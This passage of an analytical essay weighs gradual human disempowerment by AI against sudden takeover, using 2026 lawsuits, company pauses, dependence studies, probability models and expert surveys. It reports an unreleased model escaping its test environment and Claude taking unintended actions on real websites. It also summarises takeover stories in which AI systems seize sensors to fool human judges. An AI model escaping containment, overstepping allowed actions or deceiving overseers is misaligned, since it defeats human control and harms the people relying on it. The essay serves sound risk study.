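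Law seems the most likely of these checks to survive. LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that people who worry about the far future sometimes give too little weight to the tools of economics, political science and law, and that applying these tools tends to make bad futures look less likely. It also accepts that liberal institutions would need updating, perhaps radically, to include AI systems. But law depends on the other checks, because investigators rely on employees who are willing to talk, and courts rely on officials who can enforce a judgment while it can still have an effect.

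Grace's comparison therefore holds well for AI systems that do a small share of the work inside human organisations, and less well as that share grows. Corporations also become a less reassuring example, because a company with no human staff has no employees who might refuse an order, and it can act as fast as its software. Grace adds that corporations' goals overlap with people's enough that many people are glad corporations exist. Some of that overlap comes from needing human workers and customers, so it could also shrink as AI systems do more of the work.

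### Resistance in 2026

Events after Jedlička's paper appeared in August 2026 partly supported his argument. On 12 November, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, asking a San Francisco court to stop them from developing or deploying new models. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, the groups relied on a California law against unfair competition and cited recent cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that AI might destroy humanity. Using those warnings to try to stop development is close to Jedlička's idea of a self-defeating prediction.

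State governments went to court too. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November. In October, eight other states sued OpenAI over harm to users and sought to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it could ensure that the models were aligned with human values.

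Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) described three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, though most of that bill's measures would take 18 months to start. None of the proposals was law, but the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, already had powers it could use. It subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

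The companies also sometimes held back. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributed the pause to early evidence that a coming model might reach the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused again in September and said it expected more pauses in future, though it released a new model in November. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

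All this counts against Christiano's fear that people might never get a warning shot. They got several, and campaigners, state governments, legislators and companies reacted within months. But most of the measures concern models that developers have yet to build or release, so they would slow the growth of AI's influence without taking back any job that AI systems already do. Anthropic withdrew access that Claude already had, but only in its own tests, where no customer depended on it. Nobody had yet tried anything as hard as removing AI from a bank or grid operator that had let its staff go.

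### Dependence in 2026

OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users by September, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, but that figure doesn't measure how many people would struggle without AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of dependence in what people wrote. Two of its four main authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper. The other two worked at Anthropic, whose product the paper studied.

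The study covered 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model removed plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three dangers: that the user might come to believe something false, hand moral judgements to the AI, or let it make decisions that ought to reflect the user's own values. In a trial, over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, since random guesses would meet it about 63 per cent of the time if every level were equally common.

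Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for decisions. About 1 in 2,500 showed severe reliance, with users writing things like "I can't get through my day without you". Rates varied widely by subject. Around 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate rating for one of the three dangers, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

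These figures describe single conversations in one week, so they can't show how many people depend on Claude or how hard they would find it to stop. They also concern a narrower kind of disempowerment than the irreversibility premise does. Someone who lets Claude write every message to his girlfriend gives up some control over his own life without giving up any over the economy. Sharma and colleagues suggest the two are linked, because people will probably have to compete with other people who use AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If those users do better while letting the AI make their judgements, more and more work could stop reflecting human values even though people still nominally do it.

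Claude seldom pressured users. They asked what to do or say, and usually accepted the answer with little argument. This is a problem for Davidson's hope that people will respond as difficulties appear, because people who give up their judgement may be content to do so. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell why, and changes in who gave ratings might explain the increase.

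Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that someone had acted on Claude's words against their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted and regretting it, but stayed high when users had adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it. A company that relied on ratings to find its mistakes would therefore notice the regretted messages but miss the false beliefs.

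## Would a gradual loss of influence be a catastrophe?

Hardly anyone would deny that it would be a catastrophe if AI systems killed most people to take control of the world, but it would be less obvious what had gone wrong if people gave up their influence peacefully and lived well afterwards. The gradual route could lead to either outcome, so the severity premise has to cover both.

Suppose Ines lives in 2090 in a large flat by the sea. She has excellent doctors, has never needed a job, and is far richer than most people were in 2026. Nobody has ever threatened her. She votes every four years, but every party adopts whatever programme its AI advisers write. AI systems run the economy and spend 99.9 per cent of its output on projects that no person chose and few people understand.

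### From a small share to too little to live on

Ines has suffered what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. She has plenty, but people's share of influence has shrunk to almost nothing. They compare the cultural side of this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who in some ways make more elaborate art and share it more widely than ever, yet remain marginal in the states where they live. In government, relative disempowerment could come with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Kulveit and colleagues still consider it an enormous loss, even if nobody's quality of life falls, because humanity can no longer direct resources towards ends it chooses.

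Absolute disempowerment could follow if AI systems outbid people for land and energy. Firms might also stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on, once people account for only a tiny part of spending. Some goods, such as virtual entertainment and drugs that make people feel good, could stay very cheap even if people were unable to afford food.

Duvenaud explained in his interview with Wiblin how the first condition could turn into the second. Early on, almost everything gets cheaper, and people may live comfortably for a long time while the machine economy grows. The danger comes after that economy has doubled many times, when some basic resource, perhaps land or power, becomes scarce again and people have to compete with machines for it.

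Suppose the machine economy doubles every five years and the price of land and energy rises with it, while Ines's income doubles every ten. If she spends 1 per cent of her income on land and energy at the start, the same amount of them takes 32 per cent after 50 years, and she can't pay for it after 67 years. By then she could buy about 100 times as much of anything whose price had stayed the same.

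This happens only if Ines has to buy or rent. If she owns her flat and its solar panels, rising prices make her richer, and she can stay for as long as the law protects her. Duvenaud doubts that it would keep doing so. He imagined a small group living in luxury on an acre of land, and a government that came to see them as criminally decadent because the same land and energy could run millions of virtual beings it considered more deserving. People who lived on government payments might also turn against one another. If the total is fixed, one group can get more only if others get less, so each has a reason to argue that the others' way of life deserves less. Whether relative disempowerment becomes absolute therefore depends heavily on whether people's property rights are still enforced.

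Whether a gradual loss of influence would be a catastrophe also depends on how ambitious the AI systems' goals are. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024), the philosopher Adam Bales points out that systems with modest goals would need little, although enough of them together could still strip an area bare, as locusts do. Even very ambitious systems might spare the Earth once they could work elsewhere. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an economy that had spread through the solar system could leave it alone and lose almost no energy. Competition for resources would be worst before the economy spread that far. Duvenaud accepted that keeping people alive might be very cheap, and said he had no conclusive argument that they would eventually lose even a small income.

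He worried more about how vulnerable they would be. Like Kulveit, he compared them to kings who became figureheads and kept only a small share of the surplus. Britain's royal family still has its palaces, but the Bolsheviks shot Nicholas II of Russia and his family sixteen months after he abdicated in March 1917. Whoever holds power decides what happens to a ruler who has lost it, so Ines's comfort is poor evidence that she is safe.

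### Has Ines's world lost its potential?

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", a definition that Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* examines. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) lists three forms it could take: humanity could die out, civilisation could collapse and never recover, or civilisation could survive but remain locked into a terrible form with little or no value. He calls the last an unrecoverable dystopia and allows that most people living in one might want it.

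If Ines's world is an existential catastrophe, it must be an unrecoverable dystopia, and her comfort doesn't rule that out. If people can never change course and the AI systems' projects are worthless, humanity has lost nearly everything it might have achieved. But as the Convergence Analysis essay notes, Ord counts any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to as part of "humanity". If the AI systems are moral agents and use the economy to live good lives, Ines's lack of influence might not be an existential catastrophe.

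People may also keep a slim chance of recovering their influence. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define such a catastrophe as a loss of potential or as a loss of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. Suppose people once had a 50 per cent chance of a future worth 100 and now have a 1 per cent chance, with the alternative worth nothing in both cases. The best future is still possible, so in one sense they have kept their potential, but the expected value has fallen from 50 to 1. The distinction matters more for gradual disempowerment than for extinction, which leaves no chance of recovery.

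Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss. Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build flourishing lives, for instance because they can't get food or form friendships. Disenfranchisement means that humans no longer influence the shape of civilisation. Bales developed these terms for cases where AI systems seize power, but they also fit cases where people give it away.

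Ines can make a good life for herself, so she is not incapacitated, but she is almost completely disenfranchised. Whether she is dominated depends on whether unused power counts as domination. The systems could cut off her electricity tomorrow and nobody could stop them, but they never have. Some philosophers would say that the systems dominate her just by having this power, as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. Others would say she is dominated only if the systems interfere with her.

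### The case for accepting it

Matthew Barnett, who favours property rights for AI systems, objects to using "disempowerment" for very different outcomes. In 2024 he criticised a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung, which Leong (2024) had shared in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. Barnett complained that the word covered both people who receive less than 1 per cent of the world's income but live very well, and people whom AI systems keep poor and oppressed. He considered the first outcome acceptable and roughly what to expect. Dung replied that he had mainly meant oppression or extinction, though he thought the milder outcome would be significant too.

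Barnett went further in a comment on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, arguing that peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view. The aristocracy lost relative power in the Industrial Revolution, and few people regret it. Aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, since the whole economy was growing, and industry improved the lives of most other people. People might similarly gain from trading with AI systems, whose own interests may matter morally. Barnett would let AI systems pursue their own goals as long as they obey the law, as parents do with their grown children.

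Duvenaud used the same history to make people worry. As he understood it, the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer. Historians could settle whether he was right, but their answer wouldn't decide the argument, because the Industrial Revolution would still have benefited millions of other people. Barnett's comparison holds only if AI systems can benefit in the same sense as those people did.

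In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a thread of brief posts, Barnett says that AI systems with goals unlike ours will probably be conscious and share human social and moral concepts. He calls it largely arbitrary to put human values ahead of theirs. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in AI, and if he is wrong about it, the result might be what Bostrom called a "Disneyland with no children", a civilisation that keeps growing with nobody to enjoy it.

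Bales argues that even if the systems are conscious, and it might be just for them to have more influence than people once they exist because they outnumber people, it doesn't follow that people should want this when deciding whether to create them. Barnett's comparison with children leaves out the choice of whether to create the systems.

Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked what people would have to trade when machines did almost everything better, and what "lawfully" would mean when people had also lost their influence over the law. Barnett answered that people could live off their property, as retirees do. He added that the law protects each person even though the rest of society could already overpower her. Turner asked whether chimpanzees could have set up a law that kept humans out of their habitat.

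Turner's comparison is a little unfair, because people can write contracts and AI systems would inherit a working legal system. But the law protects a weak person partly because most other people want the same protection for themselves, and AI systems could protect one another without protecting people.

Davidson writes in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that it might be a grave mistake not to hand over control to aligned AI, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI could be better in every respect. He compares keeping humans in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Handing over decisions could even increase people's effective control, just as a patient who lets a surgeon operate is more likely to get what she wants.

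His argument assumes strong evidence that the AI is aligned, so it is a good reason not to treat every delegated decision as a loss. But it doesn't justify Ines's world, where the systems' projects serve ends that no person chose. Also, a ten-year-old eventually gets to make her own decisions, while people who hand over control to far more capable systems may never be able to take it back.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) proposes making control of AI less central to the discussion. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals whose outcomes aren't already certain, and reliably achieve them. Controlling the fields isn't enough for a farmer who can't cook, because he goes hungry even after a great harvest. Conversely, people might keep control of what they care about, such as food and friendship, without directly controlling AI systems. They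 could also lose that control without any AI gaining it, for example if AI accidentally disrupted the food supply.

Chin and colleagues also describe different levels of control. Ines is in control when she decides to visit her sister and gets there. She doesn't control whether she gets richer, which happens whatever she does, or where the economy goes, which she can't change. If AI systems had persuaded her to want only what they were going to provide, she might seem to get everything she wanted, but she would no longer be setting her own goals. This definition describes what Ines has kept much better than the word "disempowered" does, but it doesn't determine how much the control she has lost is worth.

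### A galaxy without human influence

Wei Dai wrote in the comments on Christiano's essay that peacefully losing most of the universe could be almost as bad as a violent collapse. His reason was "astronomical waste", the good that people could have done with the lost resources.

Bales describes a similar case in which people keep most of the Earth's resources and AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. The systems might leave people these resources because they care a little about them, or because people have weapons that make an attack too risky. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so if the good that people can do grows in proportion to their resources, they have lost practically all the good they could have done. Someone who mainly wants people on Earth to live well would say they had lost very little. Bales leaves open whether this outcome is bad, partly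 because it depends on whether morality is "insatiable", meaning that it always demands more resources if they are available.

*Beyond Existential Risk* takes a position in between, arguing against treating the future's value as all or nothing, partly because different groups may divide its resources. Suppose people could have had a trillion times their present resources but get only 1 per cent of that. If value is proportional to resources, they lose 99 per cent of the possible value. If each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of value, they still get ten of the twelve possible increases, or 83 per cent of the possible gain.

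In his strongest version of the gradual argument, Davidson also argues that people would have little selfish reason to resist losing the galaxy. The people in charge wouldn't expect to die, only to see the universe wasted by human standards. People might therefore find it fairly easy to accept an outcome that Dai considers nearly as bad as violence.

### What would settle the argument?

Wiblin asked Duvenaud how he divided the chance of a bad outcome between sudden and gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud gave a single figure, a 70 to 80 per cent chance of doom by 2100. By "doom" he meant a world in which he could see that almost everything he valued had been destroyed, though people might still exist in some form, for instance as poor digital copies that nobody ever ran. He thought that in the most likely future, gradual disempowerment would go some way before alignment failed or a much faster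 takeover happened, so his figure is not an estimate for the gradual route alone.

He reasoned mainly from the very general pattern that every animal so far has had to evolve into something unrecognisable or die out. He expects competition to replace people too, unless they achieve something no other group of beings has managed.

He then said his estimate would be 5 to 10 per cent if he valued a future of flourishing competition for its own sake. The remaining danger would be a single dominant power that permanently imposed the wrong values. Two people who agree with all of Duvenaud's forecasts could therefore give estimates at least 60 percentage points apart. Other disagreements also involve both facts and values, to varying degrees.

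| Question | Facts that matter | What people could still disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Would Ines stay safe and well fed? | How scarce land and energy become, and whether anyone enforces her rights | Very little, since nearly everyone thinks destitution would be terrible |
| Should people hand decisions to aligned AI? | How strong the evidence of alignment is, and whether people could take the decisions back | How much it matters that people choose for themselves, even if they choose badly |
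| Could AI systems' success make up for people's loss? | Whether the systems are conscious, and what they would do with the resources | Whether their interests count as much as people's |
| Would keeping the Earth be enough? | Whether AI systems would leave it alone | Whether more resources always allow proportionally more good |

Duvenaud thought people didn't need to settle the moral questions first. If they stay in charge, they can decide later whether to fill the galaxy with new kinds of minds and leave the Earth as a nature reserve, but they can't reconsider once they lose control. Wiblin pointed out that some things might be valuable whether or not people ever endorse them, in which case machines could create a good future that no human would have chosen. Duvenaud accepted that this was possible in principle but thought it would be a strange exception.

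His argument is a good reason to be careful about any loss of influence that people can't reverse, even one that leaves them rich. It is weaker if there are already AI systems whose interests count, because those systems would have to wait while people made up their minds. It also assumes that people would use the time to think, and Ines's neighbours might be happy not to.

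## How much does a second route add to the risk?

Duvenaud's estimate covers sudden and gradual losses of control together, so it doesn't show how much danger would remain if a sudden takeover were impossible. The remaining danger depends on how likely people are to lose control gradually if no AI seizes it, and on how many failures the two routes have in common.

### Sotala's argument from several routes

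Sotala argued in 2016 that the risk of AI catastrophe is disjunctive, meaning that several routes lead to disaster and any one of them is enough. This was a response to critics who sometimes object that catastrophe requires a long chain of events. In their view, an AI has to escape from its developers, become powerful enough to take over the world, and do both before anyone notices, and every extra step makes catastrophe less likely.

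Sotala listed four ways in which AI could gain a decisive advantage over people. Three are sudden. If hardware is cheap enough by the time someone writes the first program with general intelligence, millions of copies could run immediately. Machines might repeatedly design faster machines, or AI might repeatedly design cleverer AI. The fourth is the gradual shift of work and responsibility to AI systems. If he is right, blocking three of the four still leaves humanity at risk from the other.

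This kind of argument is easy to abuse, because people can make almost any outcome look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps, or likely by listing enough routes to it. Sotala noted that his four routes can combine. An AI that had gained influence slowly might then find a way to make itself far more capable, and counting that future twice, once as gradual and once as sudden, would overstate the risk.

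### Major strategic advantage

In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), a book chapter, Sotala also questioned how capable an AI has to be to be dangerous. He discussed "crucial capabilities", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation, which could appear long before AI surpasses people at everything. How much skill an AI would need depends on the defences it meets, and it may not need superhuman skill. Sotala pointed out that whoever controls a nuclear arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence.

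He therefore replaced the decisive strategic advantage with a major strategic advantage, which lets an AI pose a catastrophic risk to human society even if the AI could never rule that society. He defined a catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill at least ten million people. An AI that wrecked civilisation and itself in the same attack would have had a major strategic advantage. People have gained such an advantage from weak starting positions. In 1920 Adolf Hitler was a speaker for a small party in Munich, and within 25 years he had started a war that killed tens of millions, without ever dominating the world.

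The lower threshold also changes when an AI might act. Suppose a system has a 5 per cent chance of taking over now, but only a 2 per cent chance if it waits, because a stronger rival will probably act first. It has a reason to try now, and a failed attempt could still kill millions.

Sotala classifies the gradual takeover as a case of major strategic advantage. The AI systems may not need formal authority. He imagines a company whose AI officially only gives advice, but has never been wrong, so nobody will risk their job by ignoring it.

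Sotala's definition fits this case badly because it counts deaths. Ines has a flat by the sea and a meaningless vote, in a world where AI systems may have killed nobody. Humanity could also lose ten million people to an AI cyberattack, recover, and stay in charge. Sotala does connect the two kinds of harm, since a lesser catastrophe could strain institutions so much that another AI project goes wrong with worse results. But showing that fairly weak AI could kill ten million people doesn't show that it could permanently take people's influence away.

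### What the gradual route adds

Let *D* be a catastrophe by the decisive route and *G* one by the gradual route. Then

P(*D* or *G*) = P(*D*) + P(*G* and not *D*).

The last term can't be negative, so a second route never lowers the total, though it may add nothing.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30 per cent chance that AI systems become dangerously misaligned and, if they do, a 30 per cent chance that they take over decisively. The risk from a decisive takeover is then 9 per cent. There is also a 21 per cent chance that AI is misaligned but does not take over decisively. In that case, the gradual route adds to the risk only if all five of its premises hold: delegation, retention, correlation, irreversibility and severity. If each premise has a probability of 0.5, given the ones before it, all five hold about 3 per cent of the time, and the total risk rises from 9 to 9.7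 per cent. If each has a probability of 0.9, all five hold 59 per cent of the time, and the total is 21.4 per cent.

The words "given the ones before it" matter. If the five premises always held or failed together, and each had a probability of 0.5, the probability that all five held would also be 0.5, and the total would be 19.5 per cent instead of 9.7.

So far the total can't exceed 30 per cent, because both routes need misaligned AI. Kulveit and colleagues think the gradual route doesn't need it, so that route could also occur in the other 70 per cent of futures. The table shows what happens if the premises are just as likely in those futures, and if retention is much less likely there because obedient AI systems pass the gains on to their owners.

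| Probability of each premise | Total if the gradual route needs misalignment | Total if it doesn't | Total if it doesn't, but retention is only 0.1 likely without misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.7% | 11.8% | 10.1% |
| 0.7 | 12.5% | 24.3% | 14.2% |
| 0.9 | 21.4% | 62.7% | 26.0% |

In the bottom row, the total varies by more than 36 points depending on one premise. Davidson and Kulveit disagree about roughly this premise. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite alignment being solved is a tenth as likely as the better-known dangers, which puts him much nearer the last column.

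Sotala's warning matters most when the premises of the gradual route are likely to hold. Suppose, with the same numbers, that governments make a decisive takeover impossible but do nothing about misalignment. The 9 per cent of futures that would have ended in a takeover still contain misaligned AI, so the gradual route now applies to them as well. If that route requires misalignment and each of its premises has a probability of 0.9, the total risk falls only from 21.4 to 17.7 per cent. If each premise has a probability of 0.5, the total falls from 9.7 to 0.9 per cent, so blocking a decisive takeover is nearly enough.

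Adding a second route can't itself lower the total risk, but someone's reasons for believing in that route can also make the first seem less likely, and the total may then fall. For example, someone may turn to the gradual route because they no longer expect sudden jumps in capability, and so cut their estimate of the chance of a decisive takeover by misaligned AI from 30 per cent to 10 per cent. If they give each premise of the gradual route a probability of 0.5, their total falls from 9 per cent to 3.8 per cent, even though they now count two routes. If they give each premise a probability of 0.9, their total rises to 18.9 per cent.

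### What the two routes share

Several researchers have written stories about how AI systems might take control, and seven of the best known show how far the routes overlap. Christiano wrote three of them, including the two parts of *What failure looks like*. In his third, AI systems learn to make the world look good to human judges, and people patch each failure they notice. Eventually the systems seize the cameras and other sensors so that everything looks good forever.

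Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, wrote two stories about automated industries. In the "flash economy", several systems become superintelligent within months, and each runs much of an industry. Many people get free housing and luxuries in the first year. By the second year they depend on the machines and can't resist them, and the machines gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen. The "production web" ends similarly but takes longer. Of the remaining two stories, the one most readers remember from Bostrom's book has a single AI quickly becoming superintelligent. In Kokotajlo's, one project pulls ahead even though progress is smooth.

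| Story | Sudden jump in capability? | Who ends up in control | What the systems pursue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single superintelligence | Yes | One system | A badly chosen goal, or one that training produced by accident |
| Flash economy | Yes | Many systems | Output in their own industries |
| Christiano's Part I | No | Many systems | Targets that are easy to measure |
| Christiano's story about sensors | No | Many systems | A world that looks good to people |
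| Production web | No | Many systems | Output |
| Christiano's Part II | No | Many systems | Influence, in the service of goals that training produced by accident |
| Kokotajlo's leading project | No | One system | A badly chosen goal, or one that training produced by accident |

All seven involve misaligned systems that can make and carry out long plans, so a reliable way to give AI the intended goals would prevent all of them. They also require AI to keep improving without interruption, and Jedlička observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume the same. A long halt in AI development would make both routes less likely.

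Smooth progress in AI doesn't guarantee a gradual loss of control. Kokotajlo's story has no sudden jump but ends in a decisive takeover. Christiano's story about sensors begins with years of delegation and ends with the use of force. In the flash economy story, capability jumps within months, but people still let the machines take over their industries before losing the ability to resist.

The stories differ most in the mistakes people have to make. If one AI can become unstoppable within days, one developer has to make only one bad decision, and nobody gets a chance to correct it. In the slower stories, companies and governments have to keep installing dangerous systems for years, either because competition pushes them to continue despite accidents or because they believe they have fixed the faults.

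The gradual scenarios require alignment to be moderately hard. If people could permanently fix faults as they appeared, no catastrophe would follow. If nobody could fix them at all, early systems would fail so often and so alarmingly that people would probably stop using them. The worst case lies between these extremes, where repairs work on weaker systems, people hand over more control as a result, and the repairs then fail on stronger systems. A sudden takeover doesn't depend on this pattern, because it leaves no time for repairs. Evidence that governments respond well to accidents should therefore lower estimates of the risk from the gradual route, but hardly change estimates of the risk of a takeover within days.

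Because the stories overlap, adding up their probabilities can overstate the total risk. Suppose AI is misaligned and each of the seven stories then has a 10 per cent chance of coming true. If no two can happen together, the chance of at least one is 70 per cent. If they are independent, it is 52 per cent. If they always come true together because they all depend on the same further condition, such as governments failing to act, it is 10 per cent.

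### How researchers have divided the risk

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They published the results the next year in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and give the probability of each of five scenarios: a single superintelligence, the two scenarios in Parts I and II of *What failure looks like*, a war that AI had made worse, and deliberate misuse.

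The median probabilities for the five scenarios ranged only from 10 to 12.5 per cent, while the median for "other scenarios" was 20 per cent. But individual answers varied widely. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, and 64 per cent of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10 per cent or less. Their median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0, for random answers, to 6, for the certainty of a fair dice roll. But 69 per cent had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since they entered the field, which fits the shift in arguments that Adamczewski described in 2019.

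These answers assume that a catastrophe has happened and divide the probability among scenarios, so they don't show how likely a catastrophe was. If a researcher gives Part I a 15 per cent share and thinks the overall risk is 10 per cent, Part I accounts for 1.5 percentage points. The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* also defined a catastrophe very broadly, as any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out in the comments that this seemed to include a nuclear war that aligned AI would have prevented if anyone had built it. One of the survey's researchers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear.

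Few people have published separate figures for the two routes, but Critch did in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI* (2024). He gave a 35 per cent chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result. He gave a further 50 per cent chance that people would survive that stage, gradually cede control of the Earth to AI, and then die out, for instance through pollution or lack of resources. His total was 85 per cent by 2050.

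Critch could add the two numbers because he defined them not to overlap. If a loss of control led to extinction through an automated economy, he counted it only in the 35 per cent. His figures imply that if humanity gets through the first stage, the gradual route still has about a 77 per cent chance of killing everyone. That is higher than the 59 per cent in the example with every premise at 0.9, even though Critch counts only extinction, a far more severe outcome than a loss of influence.

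His reason is that the gradual route doesn't require AI to disobey anyone. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he guessed that between 1 and 10 per cent of AI developers would accept machines replacing humanity. He expected a similar fraction of the general population to go along with it and grow more powerful as the economy stopped serving humans. One commenter replied that people who strongly oppose extinction hold most economic and political power, so the hard part would be getting them to agree that extinction was coming, and AI could help with that. This seems a serious problem for so high an estimate, since a small minority would have to prevail for years against nearly everyone else, who would want to survive.

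Larger and more recent surveys don't separate the routes as Critch did. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts estimated the probability that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe within five years. Assuming organisations and governments took no extra precautions, the average estimate was 18 per cent for AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups, and about 17 per cent for misalignment. Assuming practical, affordable precautions, the averages were 11 and 9 per cent.

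The risks from concentration of power and misalignment don't correspond to the gradual and decisive routes. Power that ends up with a few people hasn't passed to AI systems, and misaligned AI could gain influence slowly. The risks also overlap, so their probabilities can't simply be added. Each of the 24 risks had a probability above 5 per cent even with precautions, which would give a total of more than 120 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warned that catastrophes were probably correlated and that they hadn't measured the chance of at least one occurring. They also thought that experts might find it harder to picture a gradual social change reaching the threshold for a catastrophe than to picture an attack doing so.

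That threshold included a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026, used a much higher one, the death of more than a tenth of all people alive within five years. If AI progressed rapidly by 2030, the median expert gave a 10 per cent chance of AI causing this by 2100, compared with 2 per cent if progress was slow. Neither figure would include Ines's world, however little influence she had.

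Other surveys do count a loss of influence, but combine it with extinction. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 per cent for a similar question, which people at a Harvard event answered before it began. They had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, the wording was slightly different, and AI had improved a great deal between the two surveys, so it is unclear how much of the gap reflects a real difference of opinion.

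None of these surveys collected estimates of the probability needed to calculate the sum. Researchers would have to ask people to suppose that no AI system had seized control by 2100, then ask how likely it was that humanity had permanently lost control anyway. They would have to ask this separately for misaligned AI and for AI that did what its owners wanted.
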